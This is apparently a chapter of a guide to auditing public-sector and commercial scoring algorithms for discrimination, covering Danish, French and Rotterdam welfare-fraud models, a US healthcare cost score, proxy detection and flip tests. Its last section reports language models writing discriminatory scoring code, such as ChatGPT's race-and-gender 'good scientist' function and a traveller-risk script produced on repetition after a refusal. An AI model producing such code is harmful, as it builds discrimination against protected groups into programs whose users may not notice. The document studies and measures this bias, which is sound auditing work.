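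In 2019, Denmark's benefits agency, Udbetaling Danmark, had about 60 models for finding fraud. Amnesty International obtained partly redacted documents on some of them and examined four models, according to Fortune's *Denmark's renowned safety net turns into a political battleground* (2024).

One of them, Model Abroad, looks for people who have moved outside the European Economic Area (EEA) but still draw a Danish pension or child benefit. It estimates how strongly each person is tied to each foreign country, using data that include citizenship, periods of residence abroad, border crossings, and houses or cars in other countries. The agency then focuses on people with medium or high ties to a country outside the EEA. As Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) explains, the model ranks people relative to other recipients, so "medium" and "high" have no fixed meaning.

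The agency replied that ties to Denmark count for more than ties abroad. It said the model selects only people who have weak or no ties to Denmark and at least medium ties elsewhere, and that citizenship alone never produces more than a weak tie. If this is accurate, the model cannot flag anyone for foreign citizenship alone. But citizenship could still raise someone whose other ties fall just short of medium to that level. An auditor would need the model's weights to count such people, and the agency has not released them.

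Amnesty International considers the model direct discrimination regardless of its weights, and proposes tax residence as a simpler test. An official said that foreign citizens more often move abroad when they retire, which is a plausible reason for the agency's approach. But that would justify asking where a person lives, and citizenship is a poor substitute for that. Tax residence is a better indicator, although someone who hides a move may also stay on the tax register. The agency could compare both tests on past cases.

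A model called Really Single checks people who receive a supplement for living alone. It flags recipients whose circumstances are unusual, based partly on the size of the home and the number of people in it. Housing inputs appear to influence the result heavily. The model also uses income, because the agency looks for people who probably earn too little to manage without a partner's money.

The majority's habits determine what counts as unusual. A 2022 Danish study cited by Amnesty found that 3 percent of elderly people from the Danish majority lived in extended families, compared with 22 percent of those from Turkey and 41 percent of those from Pakistan. If the model flagged everyone in an extended family, it would flag elderly people from Pakistan more than ten times as often as those from the majority. The real gap could be much smaller because the model combines many inputs.

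Amnesty's evidence shows a plausible route to indirect discrimination, with some support from population figures, but nobody outside the agency can say how large the effect is. In 2023, 54 percent of the Really Single cases that the agency's control unit opened were legitimate, but this figure is not broken down by ethnicity. The agency told Amnesty that it holds no demographic data on the people it scores and overwrites its high-risk classifications, according to GIJN's *How We Did It*. It also refused access to code and data, saying they were too sensitive and would help fraudsters.

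### Spending in place of need

American hospitals and insurers use scores to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra appointments and dedicated nurses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the scores, inputs and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. The system automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3 percent and prompted doctors to consider enrolling the rest of the top 45 percent.

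The score did not use race. It predicted how much a patient would cost in the coming year, about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The score would have passed an audit that compared its predictions with actual costs.

Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport and time off work, and to distrust between Black patients and doctors. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to reach the same predicted cost. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8.

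To show how much this gap mattered, the researchers simulated a selection without it. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, information no model has in advance, and it never brought in the sick white patients who were below the threshold. The 46.5 percent is therefore not the result of a better label, although many accounts present it as one.

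In a separate experiment, the researchers measured the effect of the label by training three new models on the same kind of data, again without race, and changing only what each model predicted. The table gives the results for the top 3 percent of scores.

| Label | Black share of those selected | Share of all costs captured | Share of all active chronic conditions captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
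| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share. The illness model captured less of the spending but more of the disease, so it was better suited to a programme that exists to manage disease.

Doctors' judgement did little to correct the original score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then tried predicting a measure that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at the same score by 84 percent.

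### Finding the input responsible

An auditor who suspects a proxy can search for it systematically. Suppose an agency pays a benefit to 1,000 people from an ethnic minority and 1,000 from the majority, and uses a trained model with three inputs. Within each group, the inputs are unrelated to one another.

| Input | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in North | 80% | 20% |
| Rents from the housing association | 75% | 25% |
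| Has a varying income | 60% | 40% |

Payments are wrong for 20 percent of people whose income varies and 5 percent of everyone else, wherever they live. But investigators used to work only in North, so all the recorded errors come from there. The model has learned to flag people in North whose income varies.

The auditor begins by predicting ethnicity from the inputs. This requires records of each person's ethnicity, or an estimate from surnames and addresses. Chance would be right 50 percent of the time. Guessing "minority" for everyone in North and "majority" for everyone else is right 80 percent of the time. Guessing from the landlord is right 75 percent of the time, and guessing from income 60 percent. The best guess from all three is right 81 percent of the time.

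The next step is to rank the inputs by how strongly each predicts race. District is the strongest, followed by landlord and income. Ranking inputs by how much worse the guess gets without each one can mislead when inputs overlap. Without landlord, the guess is still right 80 percent of the time because district supplies nearly the same information, so landlord looks harmless until someone removes district. The model that guesses race should also be at least as flexible as the scoring model, or it will miss combinations of inputs that the scoring model can use.

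Auditors need to rank inputs by how much they move the score as well as by what they reveal, because an input that reveals ethnicity but has no effect on the score does no harm. In a short formula, the weights are visible. For Illinois car insurance, the auditing firm ORCAA explains how to read the multipliers for postcode and credit score from insurers' public rate filings. For more complex models, auditors can use SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. Amnesty learned from SHAP values in the Danish documents that housing mattered in the Really Single model.

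The auditor then removes or replaces the suspected stand-ins, retrains the model, and measures its accuracy and the gap between groups. The number of visits has to stay about the same, here roughly 560, so that the versions can be compared. If a version flags more people than that, the agency draws lots to decide whom to visit.

| Version | Minority visited | Majority visited | Wrong payments per 100 visits |
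|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48% | 8% | 20 |
| Without district | 45% | 10% | 20 |
| Without district and landlord | 34% | 22% | 20 |
| Without any of the three (random visits) | 28% | 28% | 12.5 |

Removing district barely narrows the gap, because the retrained model uses the landlord instead. Housing-association tenants are more likely to live in North, so the landlord also predicts where investigators used to find errors. Removing both inputs eliminates most of the gap without reducing accuracy.

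The last column requires true outcomes for people the agency checked at random. In the old records, nobody outside North has a wrong payment, so district would look essential.

### Why removing one proxy often fails

The same substitution can happen outside a model. Michigan banned car insurers from pricing by postcode but let them group risks "by territory". A territory could be anything except a postcode, such as a census tract or an area the insurer drew itself, according to The Markup's *Michigan's Fair and Reasonable Reforms Allowed Car Insurers to Charge More* (2024). The state also banned credit scores but allowed "insurance scores", which use much of the same information. None of the insurers that reporters examined had used credit scores before the ban, according to The Markup's *How We Investigated Car Insurance Loopholes in Michigan* (2024). Drivers in Black neighbourhoods continued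 to pay far more. In the 2026 study of home insurance, Michigan was among the five states with the widest gaps.

Credit history would still act as a stand-in for race if an insurer stopped using territories. The Consumer Federation of America (2024) points out that Black and Hispanic Americans have lower credit scores on average, so they pay more wherever insurers use those scores. In Durham, HART's developers planned to remove only one of its two postcode predictors. An auditor should therefore test related inputs as a group and, after each removal, check whether the remaining inputs still predict the protected attribute.

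Removing race from the inputs also fails to prevent bias when the model is trained to predict the wrong outcome. The health-care score did not use race, and it predicted cost accurately. But any model that predicts cost well will underrate the needs of patients who get less care than they need, because less is spent on them.

### When a correlated input is legitimate

Varying income is correlated with ethnicity in the example, but unlike district, it predicts wrong payments equally well in both groups, even in a random sample. Without it, the agency would find 12.5 errors per 100 visits instead of 20. That is a reasonable case for keeping it, unless another input works as well with a smaller gap between the groups. The agency would still have to defend visiting the minority 1.5 times as often as the majority when wrong payments are only about 1.3 times as common among the minority (14 percent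 against 11).

Insurers need evidence for the size of a price difference as well as its direction. If claims in a postcode cost 10 percent more, that supports a premium about 10 percent higher, and any further difference needs another explanation. In the Chicago example, claims cost less where premiums were higher. The British regulator's figures better support insurers' pricing, at least on average across the market.

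Finally, the auditor has to choose which outcome to judge the input against. Past medical spending predicts future spending well, so it would pass as a legitimate input to a score used for setting a budget. If the score is used to choose who needs a nurse, the auditor has to check how well past spending predicts illness instead.

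## Getting the code and changing one attribute at a time

A flip test scores the same record twice with only one attribute changed. It is the most direct way to find out whether a program treats women differently from men in the same circumstances, but it requires a working copy of the program, which owners are often slow to hand over.

### What to ask for

An auditor should ask for each item separately, because an owner who refuses one may release another. Each missing item rules out a different part of the audit.

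| Item | What the auditor can do with it | What is impossible without it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Find terms for protected attributes and learn how the owner built the label | Explaining where a difference comes from |
| Trained model | Score any record | A flip test |
| Variable list, with the meaning of every code | Build valid records and spot likely proxies | Interpreting the results |
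| Training data or other real records | Test realistic people and find out who was missing from the past cases | Counting how many real people a difference affects |
| Threshold and instructions to staff | Translate scores into decisions | Knowing whether a different score led to different treatment |
| Outcomes of past decisions | Compare error rates between groups | Knowing whether the flags were right |

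The source code of a hand-written rule is the model itself, but the code for a trained model contains only the instructions for training, and the weights are in a separate file. The auditor should also ask which version was in use when. Rotterdam retrained its fraud model every year, and only 70 percent of the inputs were the same in 2017–2018 and 2020–2021.

The usual way to get a public body's program is to file a records request. Lighthouse Reports sent requests to governments across Europe, and it took nearly two years to get everything needed to test Rotterdam's model. The city first released the training code, the list of inputs with their relative importance, its own performance evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. These weren't enough to calculate anyone's score, but the city released the model file after months of negotiation. Rotterdam was the only one of the dozens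 of cities contacted that released this much, although Amsterdam later gave reporters access to a model of its own.

Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each input instead. But the web page that displayed the charts also contained the real records, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city called this a mistake and asked the reporters to delete the data, but they kept it for the analysis. Auditors who can't get the real data can ask the owner for artificial records with the same statistical patterns, or ask it to run their tests on its own computers.

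Some governments also list their algorithms in public registers. The entries usually describe a program's purpose and data but not its weights, so they mainly help in deciding what to request. Rate filings, like those of American car insurers, can contain the actual multipliers. A lawsuit can bring out internal documents that a records request did not, as happened in France.

### The French family-benefit score

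France's national family-benefits agency, CNAF, has scored households for the risk of overpayment since 2010, according to Amnesty International's *France* (2024). The digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net (2026) says the agency calculates more than 13 million scores a month. The group obtained old versions of the code in 2023. These versions added up coefficients between −0.81 and +0.89 and converted the sum into a score between 0 and 1, according to Couturier's *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF*, a parliamentary question to the government. CNAF refused to release the version in use. In October 2024, La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to end the scoring. Ten more have since joined them.

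The French ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, gave the court an opinion on 3 October 2025. Its conclusions are quoted in the *Mémoire en réplique*, a court brief by the claimants' lawyer, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh. The ombudsman found that CNAF had not given enough information to establish that checking some protected groups more often was necessary and appropriate, and had not shown that there was no indirect discrimination. La Quadrature du Net describes the opinion as confirming serious discrimination, which goes further than the quoted passages. But a defendant's lack of evidence can be enough to decide such a case, because French law requires the defendant to justify its practice once claimants present facts that suggest discrimination.

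Those facts came largely from CNAF itself. In October 2025 its statistics department compared the highest-scoring 5 percent of households with all recipients. The agency gave the study to its ethics committee, which includes some of the claimants, and the study was later added to the court file. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh's *Mémoire en observations* lists the groups that were over-represented under both the old model and its replacement, including lone parents, especially lone mothers, and couples with at least one foreign partner.

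CNAF told the committee that "over-representation" was a statistical observation, not a value judgement (CNAF, *Séance du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données*, 2025). That is correct as far as it goes, because over-representation is only the first half of a case for indirect discrimination. According to its opponents, the agency also argued in court that its own study was not reliable or significant. This is less convincing, because the study covered all recipients in 2024 and, for the old model, also counted the checks actually carried out. For most groups, the share of checks was close to the share of high scores.

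CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025) gives the figures for lone parents. Large and lasting overpayments affected 31 percent of lone parents, compared with 18 percent of all households, and lone parents accounted for 27 percent of such overpayments. These figures imply that about 16 percent of recipients are lone parents. Under the old model, they made up 43 percent of the top 5 percent of scores and 49 percent of the top 1 percent. Their risk was therefore about 1.7 times the average, but their share of the top 5 percent was about 2.7 times their share of recipients. A ranking by risk can produce this gap without any error in the scores, because a moderate difference between groups often becomes larger among the highest scores. CNAF could therefore narrow the gap by checking more households, without changing the code.

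On 15 January 2026 CNAF published the code of its new model, which had gone into use that month. It continued to withhold the previous version, which the lawsuit was originally about, and five days later it was still defending secrecy in court. Its old argument for secrecy is hard to reconcile with publishing every coefficient of the new model.

CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* (2026) explains how the agency built the model, which predicts whether a household has been overpaid at least 600 euros in total over at least six months. CNAF left out sex, nationality and address from the start. It kept other sensitive inputs only if a benefit rule could explain why they were linked to overpayments. CNAF trained the model on 12,000 files that it had checked at random, and does not train it on the results of checks the model prompts. These choices address two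 objections to Rotterdam's and Durham's models, which were trained on cases that officials had picked.

The agency's defence also relies on the score's small share of all checks. Its staff made 166,000 checks based on the score in 2024, less than 1 percent of the 31.5 million checks that year. (The total fell to 29.2 million in 2025, according to CNAF's *Bilan 2025 de la prévention et de la lutte contre la fraude* (2026).) But 92 percent of the 31.5 million were automatic corrections based on data from other agencies. The score accounted for 6.5 percent of the checks made by staff, according to CNAF's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), and for 46 percent of on-site checks, the most intrusive kind. An auditor should always check which total a figure like "less than 1 percent" is based on.

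CNAF adds that people decide whom to check, and that 37 percent of households with scores of 0.9 or more had no check within a year. But the score still matters a great deal, since staff checked 63 percent of households above 0.9 and only 28 percent of those between 0.6 and 0.7. Local offices work down lists sorted by score and stop at different points, so the French system has no single threshold, and the rate of checks at each score level serves instead.

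The hardest legal question is about economic vulnerability, which is also a protected ground under French law. Several terms raise the score of households that receive particular benefits, and the claimants regard each such term as direct discrimination. CNAF replies that means-tested benefits make these inputs unavoidable, and that the model targets households with low, fluctuating incomes more than those with no income. Data from random checks support that reply as a description of where errors occur, but they don't show that scoring is necessary. That would take a comparison with alternatives, and CNAF plans to test the model against random selection and against choosing the households that receive the most money. La Quadrature du Net expected a public hearing in spring 2026, but the Conseil d'État does not appear to have published a ruling by early December.

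### Reading the published weights

The new model is a logistic regression, in which each term multiplies the odds. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't, so a 20 percent chance means odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. In the part of the model that covers recent months, a child over 19 in the home multiplies the odds by 2.1, which raises them from 0.25 to 0.525 and the predicted chance of an overpayment from 20 to 34 percent. For a household that starts at 2 percent, the same term raises the chance to only 4 percent. An auditor who tested the term on only one household could badly misjudge its effect on others.

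The result of a test also depends on which values are compared. CNAF's summary lists child maintenance among the inputs that raise the score for earlier months, with a multiplier of 1.9. But according to Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, the multiplier applies to every household that could have declared maintenance, whether or not it declared any. Changing "maintenance" to "no maintenance" would therefore leave the score the same, and only a comparison with households to which the question doesn't apply would show the difference. If an input has more than two possible values, each one needs to be tested.

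### The flip test

The program can be written as f(x, a), where a is the protected attribute and x is everything else in the record. It passes the flip test if

```
f(x, a) = f(x, a')
```

for every x and every pair of values a and a'. The output f can be the score or the decision, and the choice makes a large difference.

The invented benefit check from earlier gives 2 points for a varying income, 2 for a recent move, 1 for living in North and 1 for being female, and flags people with 4 points or more. Changing the sex of the woman in North with a varying income lowers her score from 4 to 3 and removes the flag. The table repeats the test for every combination of the other inputs. "One circumstance" means a varying income or a recent move, but not both.

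| Other inputs | Score as a man | Score as a woman | Effect on the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither circumstance, South | 0 | 1 | None |
| Neither circumstance, North | 1 | 2 | None |
| One circumstance, South | 2 | 3 | None |
| One circumstance, North | 3 | 4 | Only the woman gets a visit |
| Both circumstances, South | 4 | 5 | None, both get a visit |
| Both circumstances, North | 5 | 6 | None, both get a visit |

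Each row with one circumstance stands for two combinations, which makes eight combinations in all. The score changes in all eight, but the decision changes in only two. An auditor who picked five combinations at random and compared only decisions would miss the sex term about 24 percent of the time (0.75 to the power of 5), while one who compared scores would find it on the first combination.

To see which records matter, let s be the score without the sex term, w the points the term adds and t the threshold. The decision changes only if s is below t but s + w is not, which is the same as

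```
t − w ≤ s < t
```

Here w is 1 and t is 4, so the attribute changes the decision only for people with exactly 3 points from the other inputs. The auditor should compare scores to find out whether the attribute has an effect, and compare decisions close to the threshold to find out whom it harms. The audit report should still note a difference far below the threshold, because it may begin to affect decisions if the owner lowers the threshold or, under a rule like Rotterdam's top 10 percent, if other people's scores fall.

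If a program returns only "visit" or "no visit", the auditor can adjust a harmless numerical input, such as the benefit amount, until the decision is about to change, and then change the attribute being tested.

Even comparing scores can fail if the program uses an attribute only in some cases. Suppose it adds 2 points for men under 25. A test on a 40-year-old would find no difference, so the auditor has to vary the other inputs too. The benefit check has only eight pairs, so an auditor can run them all. Rotterdam's model had 315 inputs, which would give more than 10^94 combinations even if each input had only two possible values. For a model of that size, the practical solution is to flip the attribute in every real record available.

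The program flags 750 of the 2,000 recipients in the earlier example (37.5 percent) when everyone is set to female and 250 (12.5 percent) when everyone is set to male, a ratio of 3 to 1. With the original records, it flagged 40 percent of women and 10 percent of men, a ratio of 4 to 1. The gap is smaller in the flip test because the test changes only the recorded sex and so leaves out the effect of other differences, such as more women having moved.

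The auditor should also count how many scores rise and how many fall. If a model raises the scores of young women and lowers those of older women by the same amount, the average difference may be zero even though sex affects everyone's score.

### Reading, proving and running

An auditor can also look for a protected attribute by reading the code, or use software that analyses its logic without running it on people's records. French social-security numbers begin with 1 for men and 2 for women, so the following line adds a point for being female without mentioning sex:

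```
if number.startswith("2"):  score += 1
```

A text search for "sex" or "gender" would miss this line, though a careful reader who knew how the numbers work would catch it. But reading is slow and doesn't work for a model like Rotterdam's. The important values may also be stored outside the code, for example in a separate table of points.

Some tools can trace which fields influence the score, and would list the social-security number. Others translate the program into logical conditions and search for an x for which changing a changes the result. For the benefit check, such a tool would return a person in North with one circumstance. If it shows that no such x exists, this proves that the program passes the flip test, which testing a sample of pairs can't do. However, it requires the complete program and may take too long on a large model. It also doesn't measure how many real people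 are affected.

An auditor can run test pairs on any program that accepts records, even one nobody can read, and researchers use the method on programs written by language models. But the test would miss the line above if the auditor changed only the field called "sex", because the number would still begin with 2.

| Method | Best at finding | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading by eye | Suspicious inputs and the owner's reasons for them | Effects spread over many terms, values stored outside the code |
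| Automatic checks of the logic | Rare combinations, and proof that there are none | Disguised copies of an attribute, how many people are affected |
| Running test pairs | The size of an effect, even in a closed model | Combinations nobody tried, disguised copies of an attribute |

The methods work best in combination. The auditor can read the code to learn which fields have to change together, and use software to suggest rare cases to test.

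### Rotterdam's model, scored twice

Lighthouse Reports tested every input of the Rotterdam model, mostly in two ways. They first compared real groups, for example the men and women in the training data. Then they made two copies of the data, changed everybody to male in one and to female in the other, and scored both. They counted a score as high if it would have been in the top 10 percent of the original data. They repeated the tests on artificial records generated from the same data, in case the model behaved differently on records it had been trained on.

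Comparing the groups' average scores shows how they fared, while changing only one attribute isolates its effect. In the real data, women's scores were on average 0.01 higher than men's, but when only sex changed, the gap was unexpectedly larger, at almost 0.02. Women must have had other traits that lowered their scores, perhaps better Dutch. In the artificial data, the model flagged men slightly more often than women, although being female still raised a person's score. An auditor who compared only those flag rates could have concluded that the model favoured women.

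Parenthood showed the opposite pattern. In the real data, parents were over-represented among high scorers by a factor of almost 1.7. When the reporters changed every record to show one child, the factor was only 1.09, so most of the over-representation came from traits that parents tend to share, such as having been in a relationship.

The next table compares pairs of copies of the data.

| Everyone in one copy | Everyone in the other copy | How much likelier a flag was in the first copy |
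|---|---|---|
| Woman | Man | 1.25 times |
| Poor Dutch | Good Dutch | 2.2 times |
| Has not passed the language requirement | Passed it 720 days ago | More than 1.5 times |
| Mother with financial difficulties | Man with the opposite traits | Almost 3 times |
| Migrant mother | Single Dutch man | More than 5 times |

About 20 inputs concerned language, and the figure of 2.2 comes from changing all those on Dutch proficiency together. Testing them one at a time would have made each look less important. Another input recorded which of 265 languages a person spoke. Many people had the code 0, and the city admitted it did not know what that meant. People with this code were over-represented among high scores, while speakers of Turkish were under-represented, so the model did not penalise every minority language equally. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has found that selecting people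 as high-risk because of their language is indirect discrimination on the basis of origin. Rotterdam later concluded that the Dutch-language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, though it pointed out that some residents born in the Netherlands also have poor literacy.

The combined profiles matter because the model did not simply add up points for each trait. The effect of being a woman was 0.022 for people without children and 0.018 for people with children. The reporters chose the profiles after interviews with welfare recipients and after seeing which single traits raised the score. The factor of five is therefore close to the worst case they could construct from traits that real people have, not an estimate of how much more often the city investigated migrant mothers.

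Rotterdam's code included a bias check, a script that tested whether people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status were over-represented in the top 10 percent. The city's handbook did not mention the script, and the city confirmed that nobody had used it. The script did not cover language, so running it would have revealed one of the largest effects only indirectly. The city says it suspended the model in 2021 after similar internal assessments found bias that it could not remove. An auditor who finds a fairness test in the code should ask for its results and the date of each run.

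The reporters' data was also unrepresentative. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21 percent in a random sample of recipients. Scores in the training data were therefore too high, and so was the threshold based on them. The model flagged more than 26 percent of the records in the migrant-mother copy with that threshold, and nearly half with an estimate of the real one. Differences between groups were similar at other thresholds, so the comparisons are more reliable than the percentages.

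Without the fraud labels, the reporters could not compare error rates between groups. According to the city's evaluations, the model was 50 percent better than random selection. If random checks find a breach in 21 of 100 cases, the model would find one in about 32 of 100, so roughly two thirds of the people it flagged would have done nothing wrong. That performance is a weak justification for large differences between groups.

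### People who cannot exist

Changing one attribute can produce a record of an impossible person. If a record contains "parent: yes" and "number of children: 2", changing only the first field describes a childless person with two children. A trained model will still return a score, but its training data contained no such case, so the score may be meaningless. A hand-written rule may react to the contradiction itself, for example by flagging the record as inconsistent.

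Lighthouse Reports found more than 130 such dependencies in Rotterdam's code and data. Where fields had to agree, the reporters changed them together. The model stored a person's district in nine yes-or-no columns, so moving someone to another district meant changing two of them. Otherwise the record would have placed the person in two districts or in none. The reporters also discarded 137 artificial records that broke a rule.

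Some combinations are possible but very rare, such as a person over 60 with a small child, and the reporters acknowledged that their copies may contain such people. An auditor can check whether they matter by dropping every flipped record that doesn't resemble a real one and running the comparison again. If the gap disappears, it came from cases the program would rarely score.

Deciding what else should change with an attribute is harder when no rule dictates it. Austria's job-seeker model counted care duties only for women. In the reference case, changing a mother's sex raises her predicted chance of work from 45 to 52 percent, while for a woman without care duties it rises only from 49 to 52 percent. Both results are correct, and an average over all women would hide the larger increase.

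A woman's record may also include two years without earnings because she looked after a baby, and the auditor has to decide whether the male version of the record should have the same gap. If the auditor keeps it, the test measures only the direct effect of the sex field. If the auditor removes it, the test also covers some indirect effects, but it depends on a guess about how the man would have lived. Auditors usually change only the attribute and the fields that must agree with it, and treat the gap in earnings as a possible proxy for sex.

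### Why proxies pass

A program that doesn't use an attribute always passes the flip test for it. With the lines that use sex and district removed, the benefit check passes but still flags more women than men, because women move more often. The flip test can't detect this because it changes the sex in the record but leaves the recent move.

The same is true of the French model. CNAF left sex out, so changing it could not alter any household's score. Being a lone parent has hardly any direct effect either, since 98 percent of lone parents are in the reference category for the household's work situation, where the multiplier is 1. But lone parents make up 40 percent of the top 5 percent of scores in the part of the new model that covers recent months. CNAF says this is because the inputs follow the rules of the benefits rather than types of people, and some benefits lead to more errors than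 others. The published code is consistent with this, but it contains no information about which households receive those benefits.

A flip test can measure the effect of a proxy once the auditor has identified it. Lighthouse Reports used one to measure the penalty for speaking poor Dutch. To work out the effect on migrants, the reporters would also have needed to know how many migrants and how many other welfare recipients spoke poor Dutch. They asked Rotterdam how many of its recipients had a migrant background, but the city refused to tell them.

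## Scoring programs written by language models

In early December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Steven Piantadosi of the University of California, Berkeley, asked it to write a function that would decide from a person's race and gender whether they would make a good scientist. ChatGPT wrote one. In the version that The Story Exchange describes, only white men qualified, so the logic comes down to one line:

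```
good_scientist = (race == "white" and gender == "male")
```

Alba (2022), in *OpenAI Chatbot Spits Out Biased Musings, Despite Guardrails*, reports that the program also accepted Asian men. The two accounts may describe different runs, because the answers varied, as Piantadosi explained in The Daily Beast's *OpenAI’s Impressive New Chatbot Isn’t Immune to Racism* (2022). Winters (2022), in *The Playground is Open*, reports that a similar request produced a program that would save the lives of white and Asian children but not of African American boys.

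OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that users give such answers a "thumbs down". Piantadosi objected that this left it to users to fix the problem. Alba reports that ChatGPT soon began to refuse the request about scientists.

### Obeying a request and adding bias unasked

Piantadosi's request named race and gender, so any program that met it had to use them. The experiment showed that ChatGPT would comply with a biased request. It also revealed some of the model's own associations, since he had not said which race or gender to prefer.

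The Intercept (2022) asked ChatGPT for code to determine which air travellers present a security risk. The request named no protected attribute, but the program raised the score of anyone who was Syrian, Iraqi, Afghan or North Korean, or who had merely visited those countries. ChatGPT sometimes refused, calling such a program discriminatory, but wrote the same code when the request was repeated.

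Auditors need to distinguish bias that somebody requested from bias that the model added, because the two have different remedies. If somebody requested it, the request is the evidence, and a refusal would have prevented the harm. If the model added it, a user who doesn't want to discriminate may be running a discriminatory program without knowing it.

Most tests fall between the two. They list sex or race among the available inputs and let the model choose whether to use them. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (Chen, Tang and Storer, 2026) measured the effect of this choice by having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write functions that rate credit risk from nine inputs. When the request said to use all nine, sex substantially affected the decisions in 62 percent of the functions, compared with 21 percent when the model could choose its inputs.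 About two thirds of the bias therefore came from the instruction to use every input, and the rest from the model's own selection.

Language models still wrote such programs after the first fixes to ChatGPT. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4, its next major model, includes a request for a program that calculates attractiveness from gender and race. An early version suggested a base score of 60 for being male. The released version included a warning that attractiveness is subjective, but still offered a script that took gender and race as inputs.

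### From loaded requests to neutral ones

Liu and colleagues ran the first systematic test in 2023, using prompts closer to Piantadosi's request than to The Intercept's. They gave models the start of a function with a name such as "find_disgusting_people" and asked them to complete it. They also introduced the Code Bias Score, the percentage of generated programs that count as biased. Later studies use the same name but count different things, so their scores are not directly comparable.

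Huang and colleagues, also in 2023, used ordinary tasks such as predicting someone's income, and found bias in up to 49 percent of functions. In FairCoder, a set of tasks from 2025, the model is given a fair example and then has to write functions that rate job applicants, prospective students and patients. Tasks in Solar, from the same year, describe a person as a list of attributes, some relevant to the task and some sensitive, and require a yes-or-no decision. Solar then runs flip tests on the result automatically.

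This history made the tests more realistic. A developer is unlikely to ask for a list of disgusting people, but might well paste in a personnel database's column names and ask for a function that predicts performance.

### If-statements and machine-learning pipelines

All these tests used rules made of if-statements, like the invented benefit check. Developers also ask for machine-learning pipelines, which are programs that prepare past cases and train a scoring model on them. Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*. They had ten language models write programs for seven scoring tasks, including credit, reoffending and employee performance. Each request listed 10 to 17 inputs and allowed the program to use any of them.

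On average, a given sensitive attribute appeared in about 59 percent of the if-statement programs and 88 percent of the pipelines. The gap may exist because a language model has to write down which group gets fewer points to discriminate in an if-statement, while in a pipeline it only has to list "race" as an input, and training sets the weight later. Bui and colleagues leave the cause open.

The models used some columns and left out others. Each list also contained an ID number, a favourite colour and a favourite prime number. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, used 89.1 percent of the sensitive inputs but only 11.0 percent of these irrelevant ones. Bui and colleagues call this a deliberate choice, which slightly overstates the finding. The requests told the models to use only useful attributes, and race or sex often helps to predict outcomes in historical data. The result is consistent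 with a model that selects inputs by how predictive they look and applies no separate rule about discrimination.

A test limited to if-statements can miss a model's use of sensitive attributes in pipelines. When predicting income, Qwen2.5 Coder 32B showed no significant use of race in its if-statements but used it in 94 percent of its pipelines. In a crime-prediction task, Llama's if-statements used the sensitive attributes 90 percent of the time when there were five other inputs, but 20 percent of the time when there were 90. Its pipelines used them more than 90 percent of the time regardless of the number of inputs tested.

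Organisations increasingly hold data on sensitive traits such as ethnicity, because the EU's AI Act encourages them to collect such data to find and correct bias. If an agency that records ethnicity for its audits asks a language model to write a fraud model, the resulting model could be trained on ethnicity.

### Bias across 343 tasks

*Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (Rabbi, Ling and colleagues, 2026) extended Solar to 343 tasks, such as deciding who qualifies for a benefit, a scholarship or a licence. The task descriptions were neutral, but the attributes listed for a person included sensitive ones. Four models wrote five programs for each task. A program counted as biased if changing one sensitive attribute ever changed its decision.

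| Model | Any attribute | Gender | Race | Age | Employment status | Education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 61% | 21% | 19% | 31% | 33% | 35% |
| codechat-bison | 40% | 15% | 10% | 22% | 10% | 12% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36% | 5% | 4% | 15% | 23% | 18% |
| CodeLlama 70B | 28% | 11% | 8% | 11% | 17% | 14% |

The first column also covers religion and marital status. People usually quote this figure, but much of it comes from employment status and education, which are not protected attributes under Britain's Equality Act. Claude 3 Haiku has a higher overall score than CodeLlama, yet it used gender and race about half as often.

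Where race affected the decision, programs written by GPT-3.5 tended to favour Black people, while those written by codechat-bison tended to favour white people. An auditor who tested only for disadvantage to Black people could miss bias in their favour.

The scores also depended heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The table uses a temperature of 1.0. At 0.2, codechat-bison's overall score fell to 19 percent, while CodeLlama's rose to 65 percent, taking it from the best score to one of the two worst. A published score is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave with different settings.

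### What the score counts

The invented benefit check, which has lines of code worth one point each for district and sex, shows how much the definition of a biased program matters. The table shows the results of applying three definitions to the original program and two shorter versions, using the same 2,000 recipients as before.

| Version | The code gives points for sex | Changing sex changes some decision | Changing sex changes over 10% of decisions | Women and men flagged |
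|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Biased | Biased | Biased (25%) | 40% and 10% |
| Without the district line | Biased | Not biased | Not biased | 15% and 10% |
| Without the district and sex lines | Not biased | Not biased | Not biased | 15% and 10% |

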